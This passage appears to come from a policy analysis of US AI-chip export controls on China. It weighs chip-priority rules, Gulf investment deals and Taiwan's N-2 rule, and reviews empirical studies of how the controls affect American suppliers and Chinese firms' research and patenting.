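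Nvidia replied in September 2025 that it never deprives American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would therefore limit competition to solve a problem that did not exist. That argument has become less convincing as the shortage has worsened. But in a long shortage, American orders may never all be filled, and the priority rule would then work as an export ban, even for chips that officials consider safe to sell.

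*Export Controls*, an April 2026 analysis by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues that making H200s for China does not reduce the supply of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips for American buyers. TSMC makes the H200 on an older node and packages it differently, and the two chips use different generations of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia cannot turn a half-finished H200 into a Rubin, so the argument is sound for chips already in production. It is weaker over a year or more, because memory limits supply and memory makers can shift wafers from one generation to the next. Some American customers also still want H200s.

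The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20, but the provision was left out of the final law. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* had reported that negotiators were likely to drop it and keep a measure limiting American investment in Chinese technology companies. The proposal isn't part of the current effort either. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) named three other chip bills for the next defence act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to include them. One would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

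A narrower rule giving American buyers first call on chips is already in force. Under the January 2026 licence policy, exporters must certify that H200 sales to China will not delay American orders, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Unlike a general first-call rule, this one does not affect sales to Europe, Japan or the Gulf.

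### Chips in return for investment

The United States also uses access to chips to win investment and political alignment. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Saudi Arabia also made large investment pledges, and that November the United States approved the first chips for both countries.

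American officials argued that Gulf governments would build data centres anyway, and that it was better for them to use American chips than Huawei's. Access to American technology had already given Washington some influence over which suppliers Gulf companies used. In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company.

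The usual objection is that chips in Abu Dhabi are harder to protect from Chinese users than chips in Texas. Another is that a foreign investor who pays for a matching data centre in the United States may not increase the supply of computing there, because money is not what large American developers lack most. If the investor buys chips that an American company would have bought, the deal mainly changes who owns the data centre. The investor's promise to build in the United States is more useful if it also covers new power plants.

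A July 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to join the American AI Exports Program and offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and servers to models and applications. The groups it selects get help from government lenders such as the Export-Import Bank, but they still need export licences. To an American startup waiting for chips, this looks perverse, because public money helps a foreign buyer compete for the same supply. The government argues that a country which builds its systems around American products is likely to keep buying them. That depends on buyers trusting the United States, and some may hesitate after it used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

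### Pax Silica and Taiwan's rule

Pax Silica is a coalition that the United States formed at the end of 2025 to coordinate policy on chips, AI and the minerals they need. *How Denial Funds the Capacity it is Meant to Block* (Martín Espejo, 2026) lists the coalition's members as of April 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, were not on the list.

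Membership is meant to give countries a more secure place in the supply chain in return for keeping sensitive technology from rivals. So far the members have not acted as a bloc. Martín Espejo writes that their restrictions are uneven, that some were announced and then dropped, and that Europe is divided over how far to go.

Support and restriction seem increasingly linked within the coalition. Martín Espejo counted each member's measures by year. In 2017–19, countries with more restrictions on technology exports had no more subsidies for critical minerals than others. In 2020–24, each extra restriction was associated with about 1.2 extra mineral subsidies, and in 2025–26 with about 1.4. One likely reason is that governments that restrict technology expect China to cut off minerals in return. But the calculation doesn't adjust for the size of a country's economy, and large countries tend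 to have more measures of every kind.

Taiwan ties support to restriction to keep the world dependent on its fabs. Under what officials call the "N-2" rule, a Taiwanese chipmaker's plants abroad must stay at least two generations behind its newest process at home. The rule keeps the most advanced production and the engineers who develop it in Taiwan, and gives other countries a reason to defend the island.

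The rule limits how much protection the United States gets from subsidising TSMC. A blockade of Taiwan would still cut American buyers off from the newest chips, because the Arizona fabs could not make them. How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC plans to start making 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027, about two years after it began 2-nanometre production in Taiwan. The gap is one generation, or two if officials also count the 1.6-nanometre process that TSMC planned to introduce in late 2026.

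### When an export control becomes industrial policy

American law allows export controls for national security and foreign policy. *Export Controls* argues that the government had narrow security aims when it began its controls in October 2022, but has since used them to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy and bargain over trade. A government's aims are hard to observe, but the conditions it sets are public. A useful way to infer the aims is to ask whether a condition would still make sense if no domestic company or treasury gained from it.

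The ban on selling ASML's most advanced machines to China passes this test, because it would limit China's military chips even if no American company made chips. The requirement to screen remote users of H200s also passes, but the 25% charge does not.

The limit on H200 exports to China is harder to classify as a military or commercial measure. It is set at half the volume sold to American customers, so China's allowance grows when Americans buy more, even though 300,000 chips in China remain just as dangerous militarily. The limit makes sense only if the aim is to stay ahead in total computing power, which officials want for both military and commercial reasons. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, see the January policy as a sign of how the administration intends to put domestic capacity first.

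*Export Controls* concludes that the government should not go further and direct what Nvidia makes or whom it serves. It notes that American agencies once regulated prices and operations in transport and telecommunications, but began to give this up in the 1970s because markets did better. The comparison is persuasive for rules about who gets scarce chips, since officials know less than Nvidia about its supply chain, but less so for sales that could strengthen a foreign army, because neither the buyer nor the seller bears the resulting harm.

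Mixing the aims also makes diplomacy harder. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that negotiating export controls in trade deals puts the controls' long-term credibility at risk. The Dutch government, for example, has less reason to give up ASML's sales for security if Washington will relax its own rules in exchange for a share of the resulting revenue.

### What the policies do together

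Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, tried to separate the effects of several policies on TSMC. They used data on chip orders and fabs from 2004 to 2015 to build a model in which foundries bid for each order. The foundry that can serve the buyer most cheaply usually wins, at a price just low enough to beat its closest rival. They then asked what TSMC would have earned if today's policies had applied, and if it had built Fab 14, one of its large Taiwanese plants, in the United States.

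| Policies in force | TSMC's total profit with Fab 14 in Taiwan | With Fab 14 in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | $74.0 billion | $72.1 billion |
| US export controls | $67.8 billion | $66.3 billion |
| Chinese tax breaks for chipmakers | $70.6 billion | $68.8 billion |
| Both | $65.0 billion | $63.4 billion |
| Both, plus a US import tariff | $65.0 billion | $70.9 billion |

With Fab 14 in Taiwan, the export controls cost TSMC $6.1 billion and the Chinese tax breaks cost it $3.4 billion. Together they cost $9.0 billion, slightly less than the sum, because TSMC would lose some of the same Chinese customers under either policy. Moving the fab to America costs another $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion, whichever of these policies apply. Most of that loss comes after the fab's technology has aged, when more foundries can make the same chips and more of the buyers are in Asia.

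Only the tariff makes the American site more profitable. It adds $5.9 billion in profit by letting TSMC win American orders for older chips that would otherwise go to cheaper foreign fabs. Even so, TSMC earns $3.1 billion less than it would with no policies. American buyers pay for the gain through higher prices, which the model does not measure. The model also assumes that buyers order the same number of chips at any price, which is doubtful for AI data centres, where chips are a large part of the cost.

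The simulated export controls are also much broader than the real ones. They stop TSMC from making any chip for a Chinese customer using a process within four generations of its best, whereas the real controls still let it make ordinary phone chips for Chinese designers at advanced nodes. The $6.1 billion loss is therefore probably too high.

Zhuo and Tiew find that subsidies like those in the CHIPS Act would not make the American site worthwhile on their own, but they seem to undervalue the tax credit. They count it as $0.5 billion on a $7.8 billion fab, which is what a 25% deduction would save at the 26% tax rate they use. A 25% credit would be worth $1.95 billion, or about $1.4 billion after lost deductions. Adding their $0.8 billion grant brings the total to $2.2 billion, compared with an extra $3.0 billion in building costs and lost profit. With today's 35% credit, the total would be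 about $2.8 billion, so subsidies alone could come close to making the American site worthwhile.

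## What export restrictions do to the exporting country's own industry

TSMC's simulated loss from American export controls illustrates a common objection to them. The objection is that controls reduce sales, lower sales reduce research spending, and with less research the country loses its technical lead, which undoes the gains from its subsidies. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls the worst case a "death spiral", in which a weaker company sells less and then has even less to invest. This is plausible in an industry with such high fixed costs, because a company that sells fewer chips has to recover the cost of each design and fab from fewer sales. But the evidence that controls reduce sales is much stronger than the evidence that they go on to reduce research spending or weaken the country's technical lead.

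### What American suppliers lost

A company's sales can rise after a new export control even if the control hurt it, because the whole market may be growing. Researchers often account for this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in affected firms with the change in similar unaffected ones. Suppose a supplier's revenue grows from $100 million to $104 million after its Chinese customer joins the Entity List, while a similar supplier with no listed customer grows from $100 million to $112 million. The method subtracts the second change from the first and estimates that the listing reduced the first supplier's revenue by $8 million. This estimate is right only if the two suppliers would have grown equally without the listing.

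*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applied the method to American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It compared each supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer at the time. The comparison runs from three years before the listing to three years after.

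| Outcome | Affected suppliers in the sample | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share value, within 20 days | 156 | −2.5%, or $857 million for the average company |
| Revenue | 126 | −8.6% |
| Employees | 126 | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | 126 | No significant change |
| Term loans from large banks | 71 | About −47% |

The share value estimate uses a different method, comparing each company's share price with the price that market movements would predict. Shareholders in the 156 suppliers lost about $130 billion in total. This was a one-time loss, not a yearly loss of sales, and it may not last. The main index of chip company shares fell 8% after the October 2022 controls but later recovered, according to CSIS. The loan estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 13% to 67%, and the suppliers' credit lines did not change significantly.

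The suppliers did not find other customers within three years. Their total number of customers fell by about 13%, and they gained no significant number in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries. They dropped even Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared that these companies would be listed next or would resell the goods. They also took on fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues report a fall of 60% to 68%, but the coefficients in their results imply about 40%.

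The study may overstate the industry's total losses for two reasons. If a Chinese company replaced a lost American supplier with another from the comparison group, the method counts the change twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other. The researchers also left out 17 suppliers whose shares had fallen more after a later listing than after the first. They report similar but less precise results with those suppliers included.

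The study covers many industries and listings from 2010 to 2022, so its evidence is mostly about cutting off individual customers such as Huawei. CSIS attributes the results to the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and machines, but almost all of the financial data predate those controls.

### Exports of chips and machines after the controls

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research centre, examines controls on whole products rather than on named customers. It uses data on monthly exports of 32 products from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024, a period in which the United States introduced four rounds of new controls. Its triple-difference method compares the change in exports of restricted products to China with the changes in exports of the same products to other destinations and of unrestricted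 products to China.

American chip exports to China fell by 21.6% to 36%, depending on the statistical model, though the lower estimate is only weakly significant. American exports of chipmaking machines did not change significantly, but other countries' exports of these machines to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan.

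The restrictions hurt American equipment makers mainly by shifting growth to their competitors. Some of that growth was probably temporary, since Chinese fabs were buying early in case the Dutch and Japanese governments also restricted sales. Some of it may still have gone to American companies, because Applied Materials and KLA both make machines in Singapore.

Trade statistics have a similar problem with chips. Nvidia's processors usually go from Taiwan to the buyer without entering the United States, so lost sales barely affect American export figures. Those lost sales may account for part of the 25.8% fall that Bonnet and colleagues found in Taiwan's chip exports to China.

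Companies' own forecasts suggest that some controls have small effects. In October 2025 Applied Materials expected a BIS rule to reduce its revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 2%, in its next financial year. The rule, since suspended, extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on BIS's restricted lists.

### Whether lower sales reduced research

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* measures research spending, which the New York Fed study does not, at the 30 American and allied companies in the main chip share index. Andreas Schumacher used companies' statements to investors to decide which ones the controls had affected, then compared total research spending in the two years before and after the controls took effect.

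| Event | Research spending at affected companies | At the others |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Entity Listing, May 2019 | About +30% | About +30% |
| Controls on advanced chips and machines, October 2022 | +68% | +27% |

Patent filings also rose more at the companies affected by the Huawei listing (21%) than at other companies (12%). Patents for the later period were not yet public.

Schumacher reasonably concludes that there is no substantial evidence of harm to innovation, but the figures do not show that the controls were harmless. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls. Those controls covered AI chips and the machines for making them, so the affected companies were largely the ones that gained most from the AI boom that followed. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have grown equally without the controls, and they would not have. Schumacher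 offers the boom as one explanation, along with new government subsidies, the companies' large market shares, and their continued access to advanced customers in the United States and Taiwan.

Affected companies might have spent even more on research if they had kept their Chinese sales. Bonnet and colleagues cite other research that found American suppliers of restricted products became less innovative. But a 68% increase in research spending is hard to reconcile with a death spiral, at least in the first two years.

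### Why a forecast of total decoupling does not measure today's controls

The largest figure in this debate comes from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), which estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year if trade in chips with China stopped completely. China bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them. The $77 billion is therefore all of their chip sales to China that year, not an estimate of how any actual rule changes their sales.

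Existing controls leave most of that market open. Logic chips make up only $26 billion of the $77 billion, and just some of those are AI processors. The rest includes memory, sensors and the analogue chips in cars and appliances, most of which companies can still sell to most Chinese buyers. Long acknowledges that actual controls are limited and includes smaller scenarios, but these also start from an assumed loss:

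| Scenario | Assumed loss of Chinese sales | Lost sales | Lost research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Half | 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion |
| A quarter | 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Entity List only | 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion |

The research column is each loss of sales multiplied by 17.7%, the share of revenue American chip companies spent on research in 2024. The model therefore assumes the second step in the chain, that lower sales reduce research, so its results cannot be evidence for that step.

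Research spending at individual companies has followed sales much less closely. Between the financial years ending in January 2023 and January 2025, Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion to $130.5 billion and its research spending from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion, so only about 5 cents of each extra dollar went to research. Intel's revenue fell from $79 billion in 2021 to $53 billion in 2024, but its research spending rose slightly, to $16.5 billion. Intel cut research in 2025, so a long slump does have an effect, but a short loss of sales at a profitable company may have very little.

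Long's forecast is most useful as a rough measure of what American companies have at stake in China. Of the companies that might replace them, South Korean ones would gain the most in the forecast, $21 billion, mainly from memory. That could not happen this year, because Korean memory makers have no spare chips to sell.

### From research to the lead, and back to the subsidies

A technical lead can survive lower research spending if rivals slow down too. It is in more danger when the lost sales go to companies that compete at the same level. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers from allied economies, such as Japan and the EU, that sold to listed Chinese companies increased their revenue by about 14% to 17%. Their profits did not measurably rise, and nobody has shown that the extra sales helped them overtake American companies. Chinese suppliers also gained customers.

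Whether export controls undo subsidies depends partly on which companies get the subsidies. The CHIPS Act mainly pays for fabs, while the controls on AI chips mostly affect Nvidia and AMD, which own none. If Nvidia loses a sale in China, TSMC may lose an order, but its Arizona fab still has plenty of other orders.

Memory chips provide clearer examples of a conflict. American limits on equipment for SK Hynix's Chinese plant reportedly led its subsidiary Solidigm to drop plans for fabs in New York. Micron, which has a large CHIPS Act award, lost business when China retaliated in May 2023 by banning its chips from critical infrastructure. Micron said the ban put a low double-digit percentage of its revenue at risk. Its revenue fell 49% that financial year, and CSIS suggests that the ban contributed. The ban can explain only a little of the fall, because the year ended just three months later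 and memory prices had collapsed everywhere.

### When every chip already has a buyer

The counter-argument is that a company with more orders than chips loses little when it cannot export. If Nvidia has 100,000 processors and American customers want 120,000, it can sell all 100,000 at home. A ban on selling 20,000 of them to China then changes who gets the chips without reducing the number sold. At $30,000 each, those 20,000 chips are worth $600 million, so if Nvidia had to cut their price by 5% to sell them at home, it would lose $30 million.

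A sale at home may even be more profitable. Nvidia would owe up to $7,500 in duty on a $30,000 H200 on its way to China. Unless the Chinese buyer covered the duty, Nvidia would earn more from any American offer above $22,500.

Nvidia's results fit this argument. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Licensed sales of H200-family chips to China made up $2.4 billion, or about 2%, of that. Nvidia then stopped those sales, but forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter with no data-centre processor sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That quarter is a week longer, but revenue per week would still rise by about 4%. Nvidia also expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75%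 as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

Fast growth alone does not prove that American buyers took the chips China would have bought, because that also requires supply to be limiting sales. The memory shortage, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027, suggests that it is. Nvidia also raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, which it would be unlikely to do if it had trouble selling its products.

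The argument works less well for chips that a company has already made for China. When officials stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. AI chips were scarce then too, but American customers had little reason to want a processor Nvidia had deliberately weakened. The H200 is easier to sell elsewhere because Nvidia designed it for all its customers.

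American demand also depends partly on Nvidia's own money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing The Information, reports that by its July quarter Nvidia had made up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres. Some require it to pay the rent if a tenant defaults, and others require it to buy computing capacity. In one week in October, shares in three of the newer AI cloud companies fell by 15% to 20%. If lenders stopped financing such companies, Nvidia could have spare chips, and the loss of Chinese customers would start to matter.

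### Cloud companies that served Chinese customers

Chip scarcity protects a cloud company from export restrictions less than it protects a chip seller, because chips can be sold in another country but a data centre cannot be moved there. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November 2026 rule on remote computing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That equals nearly 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter, but the two are hard to compare because cloud contracts often last for years. If these contracts averaged five years, the total would be about $2.5 billion a year. Delayed projects may also go ahead once their owners get licences or find other tenants.

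*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers already on order there. Some operators that rented to Chinese companies now reportedly want to sell their chips, and lenders have paused financing for similar projects. An operator that finds a buyer may recover most of what it paid for the chips, but it still has the building, the power contract and the debt.

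Some sellers have gone further than the law requires. The rule allows data centres to rent a limited amount of computing to Chinese companies without a licence. Yet sellers of Nvidia chips have reportedly told some cloud companies that they will supply nothing if any capacity goes to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Even before the rule, Nvidia reportedly required foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Crosignani and colleagues found the same caution among suppliers that dropped unlisted Chinese customers. A seller loses very little by turning customers away during a shortage, because other buyers are waiting.

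The rule may cost Nvidia more than its official Chinese sales suggest. Nanos and colleagues use trade statistics to estimate that at least $11 billion of servers, many probably containing AI chips, reached China through other countries in 2026. The estimate relies on average prices, since customs records do not identify the chips inside. If it is right, stricter enforcement will cut off sales that Nvidia records under other countries. Other customers should be able to buy those chips too while the shortage lasts.

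### When each argument holds

As long as buyers outside China want more AI chips and high-bandwidth memory than companies can make, the United States can restrict sales to China without much reducing its chip designers' revenue or research. The companies most exposed are those that have already built a special chip or a data centre in Malaysia for Chinese customers.

The chain argument is stronger for products that other countries can supply and that American companies have spare capacity to make, such as machines for making older types of chip, or ordinary memory in a slump. Companies usually can't recover lost sales of these products, and a foreign competitor may use the income to improve its own product. The damage also grows with time, because the longer sales stay low, the harder it is for a company to protect its research budget.

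An export control can cost the exporting country's companies more in later years than it does at first. A Chinese data centre that has rewritten its software for another company's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia, even if the United States lifts the restriction. The loss will not appear in Nvidia's revenue until the chip shortage ends and the company needs more customers.

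## What export restrictions do to industry in the targeted country

A Chinese data centre that can no longer buy Nvidia chips must either do less computing or find another supplier. One view is that restrictions weaken the targeted industry because its companies lose machines, components and advice that nobody else can provide. Another is that restrictions protect the industry much as a tariff would, by removing the best foreign competitor and giving the government a reason to pay for a replacement. Martín Espejo compares the chip controls to Napoleon's blockade of 1806, which slowed British exports but led continental Europe to make its own textiles, sugar and dyes.

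| | If restrictions starve the industry | If restrictions shelter it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that lose imports | They shrink and cut research | They do more research to replace what they lost |
| Their domestic suppliers | They lose orders as customers shrink | They win orders that used to go abroad |
| Government subsidies | No particular change | They rise after new restrictions |
| Technical gap with foreign rivals | It widens | It may widen at first, then narrows |

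Both views can be right about different companies. If a Chinese phone maker loses access to American chips, its sales may collapse while a Chinese chip designer gets its first large order. Whether a study finds harm or growth then depends on which of the two companies it covers.

### A rule that restricted some products and spared others

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an older American rule as an unusually good test of export controls. In July 2006 BIS proposed new licence requirements for 77 categories of goods that had civilian uses but might also help China's military. Companies objected, so BIS reviewed each product's military value, the size of American sales and whether other countries sold it. It dropped 18 categories and, in June 2007, restricted the other 59, including semiconductors.

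Liu and colleagues used difference-in-differences on data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese companies that had imported any of the restricted products with those that had imported only the dropped ones. The second group makes a good comparison because American officials had considered the dropped products sensitive too.

| Outcome for importers of restricted goods | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
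| Imports of those goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in restricted technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications in other technologies | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The rule reduced imports of the restricted goods, and other countries replaced only part of the loss. But the importing companies' sales fell very little, and their research grew, both in fields related to the restricted goods and in many others. The increase in research began within two years and lasted until the data end in 2013. Private companies accounted for most of the increase.

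The importers' Chinese suppliers responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to the restricted goods rose by 361%, while their other patenting did not change significantly. This is a real change of direction, but from such a low base that it falls well short of a new industry. The increase was 0.07 applications per company per year, which took the average supplier from about one application every fifty years to one every eleven.

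When Liu and colleagues matched each importer with a very similar company, the rise in patents held up, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They identified suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, the earliest available, so a company that began supplying these customers in 2012 counts as a supplier from the start. Copying does not seem to explain the rise in patents, because the number that examiners later granted also rose, and Chinese law bars patents on inventions already known abroad.

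Some of the extra research might have happened without the American rule. BIS kept the products with the most military value in the rule, and Chinese planners would also have most wanted to make those products at home. China adopted a long-term science plan in 2006 that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The comparison accounts for differences between counties in each year, but not for national support aimed at particular products.

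### What companies lose when they join the Entity List

Chinese companies on the US Entity List lost, on average, 58% of their revenue, 33% of their employees and 36% of their assets over about five years, compared with similar companies not on the list. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) measured these losses in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, using company accounts from 2012 to 2024. They work for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.

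Revenue was 35% lower in the first year and 82% lower by the fifth, although the fifth-year figure is based only on companies added to the list before 2020. In a separate comparison by industry, revenue fell fastest at electronics and computer companies.

Albertson and colleagues suggest three reasons why restricting what a company may buy could reduce its sales so much. Its products may get worse without American parts, customers may avoid a supplier they now consider risky, or the company may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. Some of the revenue may also have moved to new affiliates, since a company on the list can set one up under another name and pass its contracts to it. The accounts in this study would show that as a loss, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot see such arrangements.

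The researchers found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, the share of a company's assets financed by its owners. They conclude that the list shrinks companies without generally putting them out of business. The evidence on closures is weak, because the sample includes only companies that published accounts for at least three years after joining the list, so any that failed within two years would be missing. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list qualified.

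Outcomes for individual companies also varied widely around the average. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after American rules cut off its supply of phone chips and it sold its Honor phone business. By 2024 its revenue had nearly returned to its 2020 level, but few companies have Huawei's cash, engineers or political support.

### Fewer patents, or more research

Several studies have produced conflicting findings on whether companies on the Entity List do more or less research. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that companies filed 9.9% fewer patents after they were added to the list. The fall was 14.0% when they gave more weight to frequently cited patents. They compared each company with others in its sector that had a similar patenting record.

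The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Companies without American co-inventors filed no fewer patents, and by one measure filed more. So the list seems to have hurt research mainly by breaking up teams, which a ban on selling chips or machines would not necessarily do. The decline was also smaller at companies that already had many patents.

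Cao and colleagues also studied companies that were not on the list, using patent citations to work out which technologies build on which others. Patenting fell in fields that relied on listed companies' technologies, and rose modestly in fields that those companies drew ideas from. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, report a similar pattern: companies upstream of those under sanctions became more productive and more original, while the sanctioned companies and those downstream suffered. They also find that decoupling in general leads Chinese companies to patent more but earn less, and describe this as reinventing the wheel. For example, a Chinese company might spend five years on research to develop a valve it used to import, which would leave it with less money and no better a valve.

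Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* that Chinese companies' research intensity, meaning research spending relative to company size, rose by 16.58% in the year after they were added to the list. Government subsidies explained part of the increase, which was larger at state-owned companies. The extra spending had little or even a negative effect on innovation. A conference poster by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, reports more innovation at listed companies and at their Chinese competitors and suppliers. State-owned companies led the improvement among those competitors and suppliers, whereas private companies had led after the 2007 rule. This shift is consistent with public money becoming a bigger part of China's response.

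Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, used data from 2010 to 2017 and found that export controls hurt innovation in the short term, because companies had to use worse imported parts and had less to spend on research. In the long run, however, companies raised their research budgets.

### Why the studies disagree

Some studies may find more research only because the companies shrank. If a company shrinks by 14% and keeps its research budget the same, its research intensity (research spending relative to size) rises by about 16%, almost exactly the increase that Hu, Yang and colleagues found. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, looked at research spending itself and found that it did not change significantly between 2015 and 2022 for companies on the Entity List, although those companies lost assets.

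Huawei, the most famous case, increased its research spending by 59% between 2018 and 2022, from 101.5 billion yuan to 161.5 billion, according to Hayakawa and Yang. The United States added the company to its Entity List in 2019. But spending had already risen by 70% in the three years to 2018, so there was no clear acceleration after the listing.

| Study | Companies studied | Years of data | Research spending | Patents |
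|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of restricted goods | 2000–2013 | +49.1% | +41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Companies on the Entity List | 2006–2021 | Not measured | −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Hu, Yang and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers on the list | 2013–2022 | +16.58% relative to company size | Little or negative effect |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Manufacturing and IT companies on the list | 2015–2022 | No significant change | Not measured |

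The effect on domestic suppliers also depends on whether the government restricts a product or a company. When it restricts a product, every Chinese buyer needs a substitute, so a domestic supplier can expect many customers. If it puts one company on an export blacklist, that company loses access to many products at once, and a supplier that develops a substitute for one of them may have only one sure buyer.

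Patents are also an imperfect measure, because they take time to appear and companies can file more of them to please officials or win subsidies. Cao and colleagues correct for the extra filings by using citations, but they judge quality only from patents filed abroad. In 2022 Chinese applicants filed only about 120,000 of their nearly 1.6 million patent applications abroad. A company that loses its foreign customers has less reason to file abroad, even if its engineers are as inventive as before.

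Studies of the years after 2018 must also separate the effects of export restrictions from those of the tariffs that the United States raised on Chinese goods at the same time. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that a tariff increase of 10 percentage points reduced a Chinese exporter's patent applications by about 11% and its research spending by nearly 10%. That is as large as the effect Cao and colleagues attribute to the Entity List. Cao and colleagues compare companies within the same sector and year, which removes much of the tariffs' influence, but some would remain if listed companies exported more to the United States than the other companies in their sector did.

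None of these studies isolates the effects of the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The 2007 study seems the most relevant, because those controls also restrict exports to a whole country and so create a national market for substitutes. Its results make it likely that Chinese suppliers have put more effort into AI chips and chipmaking machines than they would have without the controls.

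They provide much less evidence about whether the effort will succeed. In 2007 a Chinese company could still buy foreign laboratory equipment, hire American consultants and send its designs to TSMC. The present controls also restrict much of that help. Albertson and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much the controls harm a company in the meantime, though a company on the Entity List loses more than one barred only from buying the most advanced chips.

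### Whether the controls led to China's subsidies

If restrictions protect an industry partly by attracting public money, Chinese subsidies should rise after new controls. Martín Espejo counted the restrictions that the United States and its partners in the Pax Silica coalition placed on China from 2017 to May 2026, and Chinese subsidies for the same industries over the same period. Each marked tightening preceded a visible increase in subsidies.

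Martín Espejo says that this pattern does not prove causation, and the way the data are built gives further reason for caution. The counts are cumulative, so both lines can only go up and will look related whatever drives them. Many measures are also dated only by year and recorded as 1 January, so a subsidy announced in December 2022 in response to the October controls could seem to come nine months before them.

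CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that Chinese support for the chip industry came before the export controls. The science plan dates from 2006 and the Big Fund from 2014. A 2015 roadmap set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking machines, including extreme ultraviolet machines made in China by 2030. The United States began the current era of chip controls only in April 2018, when it cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. CSIS also points to solar panels and electric cars, in which Chinese companies became world leaders without American export controls to shelter them.

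CSIS accepts that the ZTE case increased China's determination. Chinese leaders treated it as a turning point, and the central government told local governments to do everything they could for the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full time on removing American technology from its production. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared future ones. Lifting today's controls would not necessarily reverse such decisions, since the company would still expect controls to return.

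Another CSIS paper, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, gives the controls more weight and argues that they have made China's push for self-sufficiency more unified and urgent. Research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly from 2021, so these figures don't settle how much the controls mattered.

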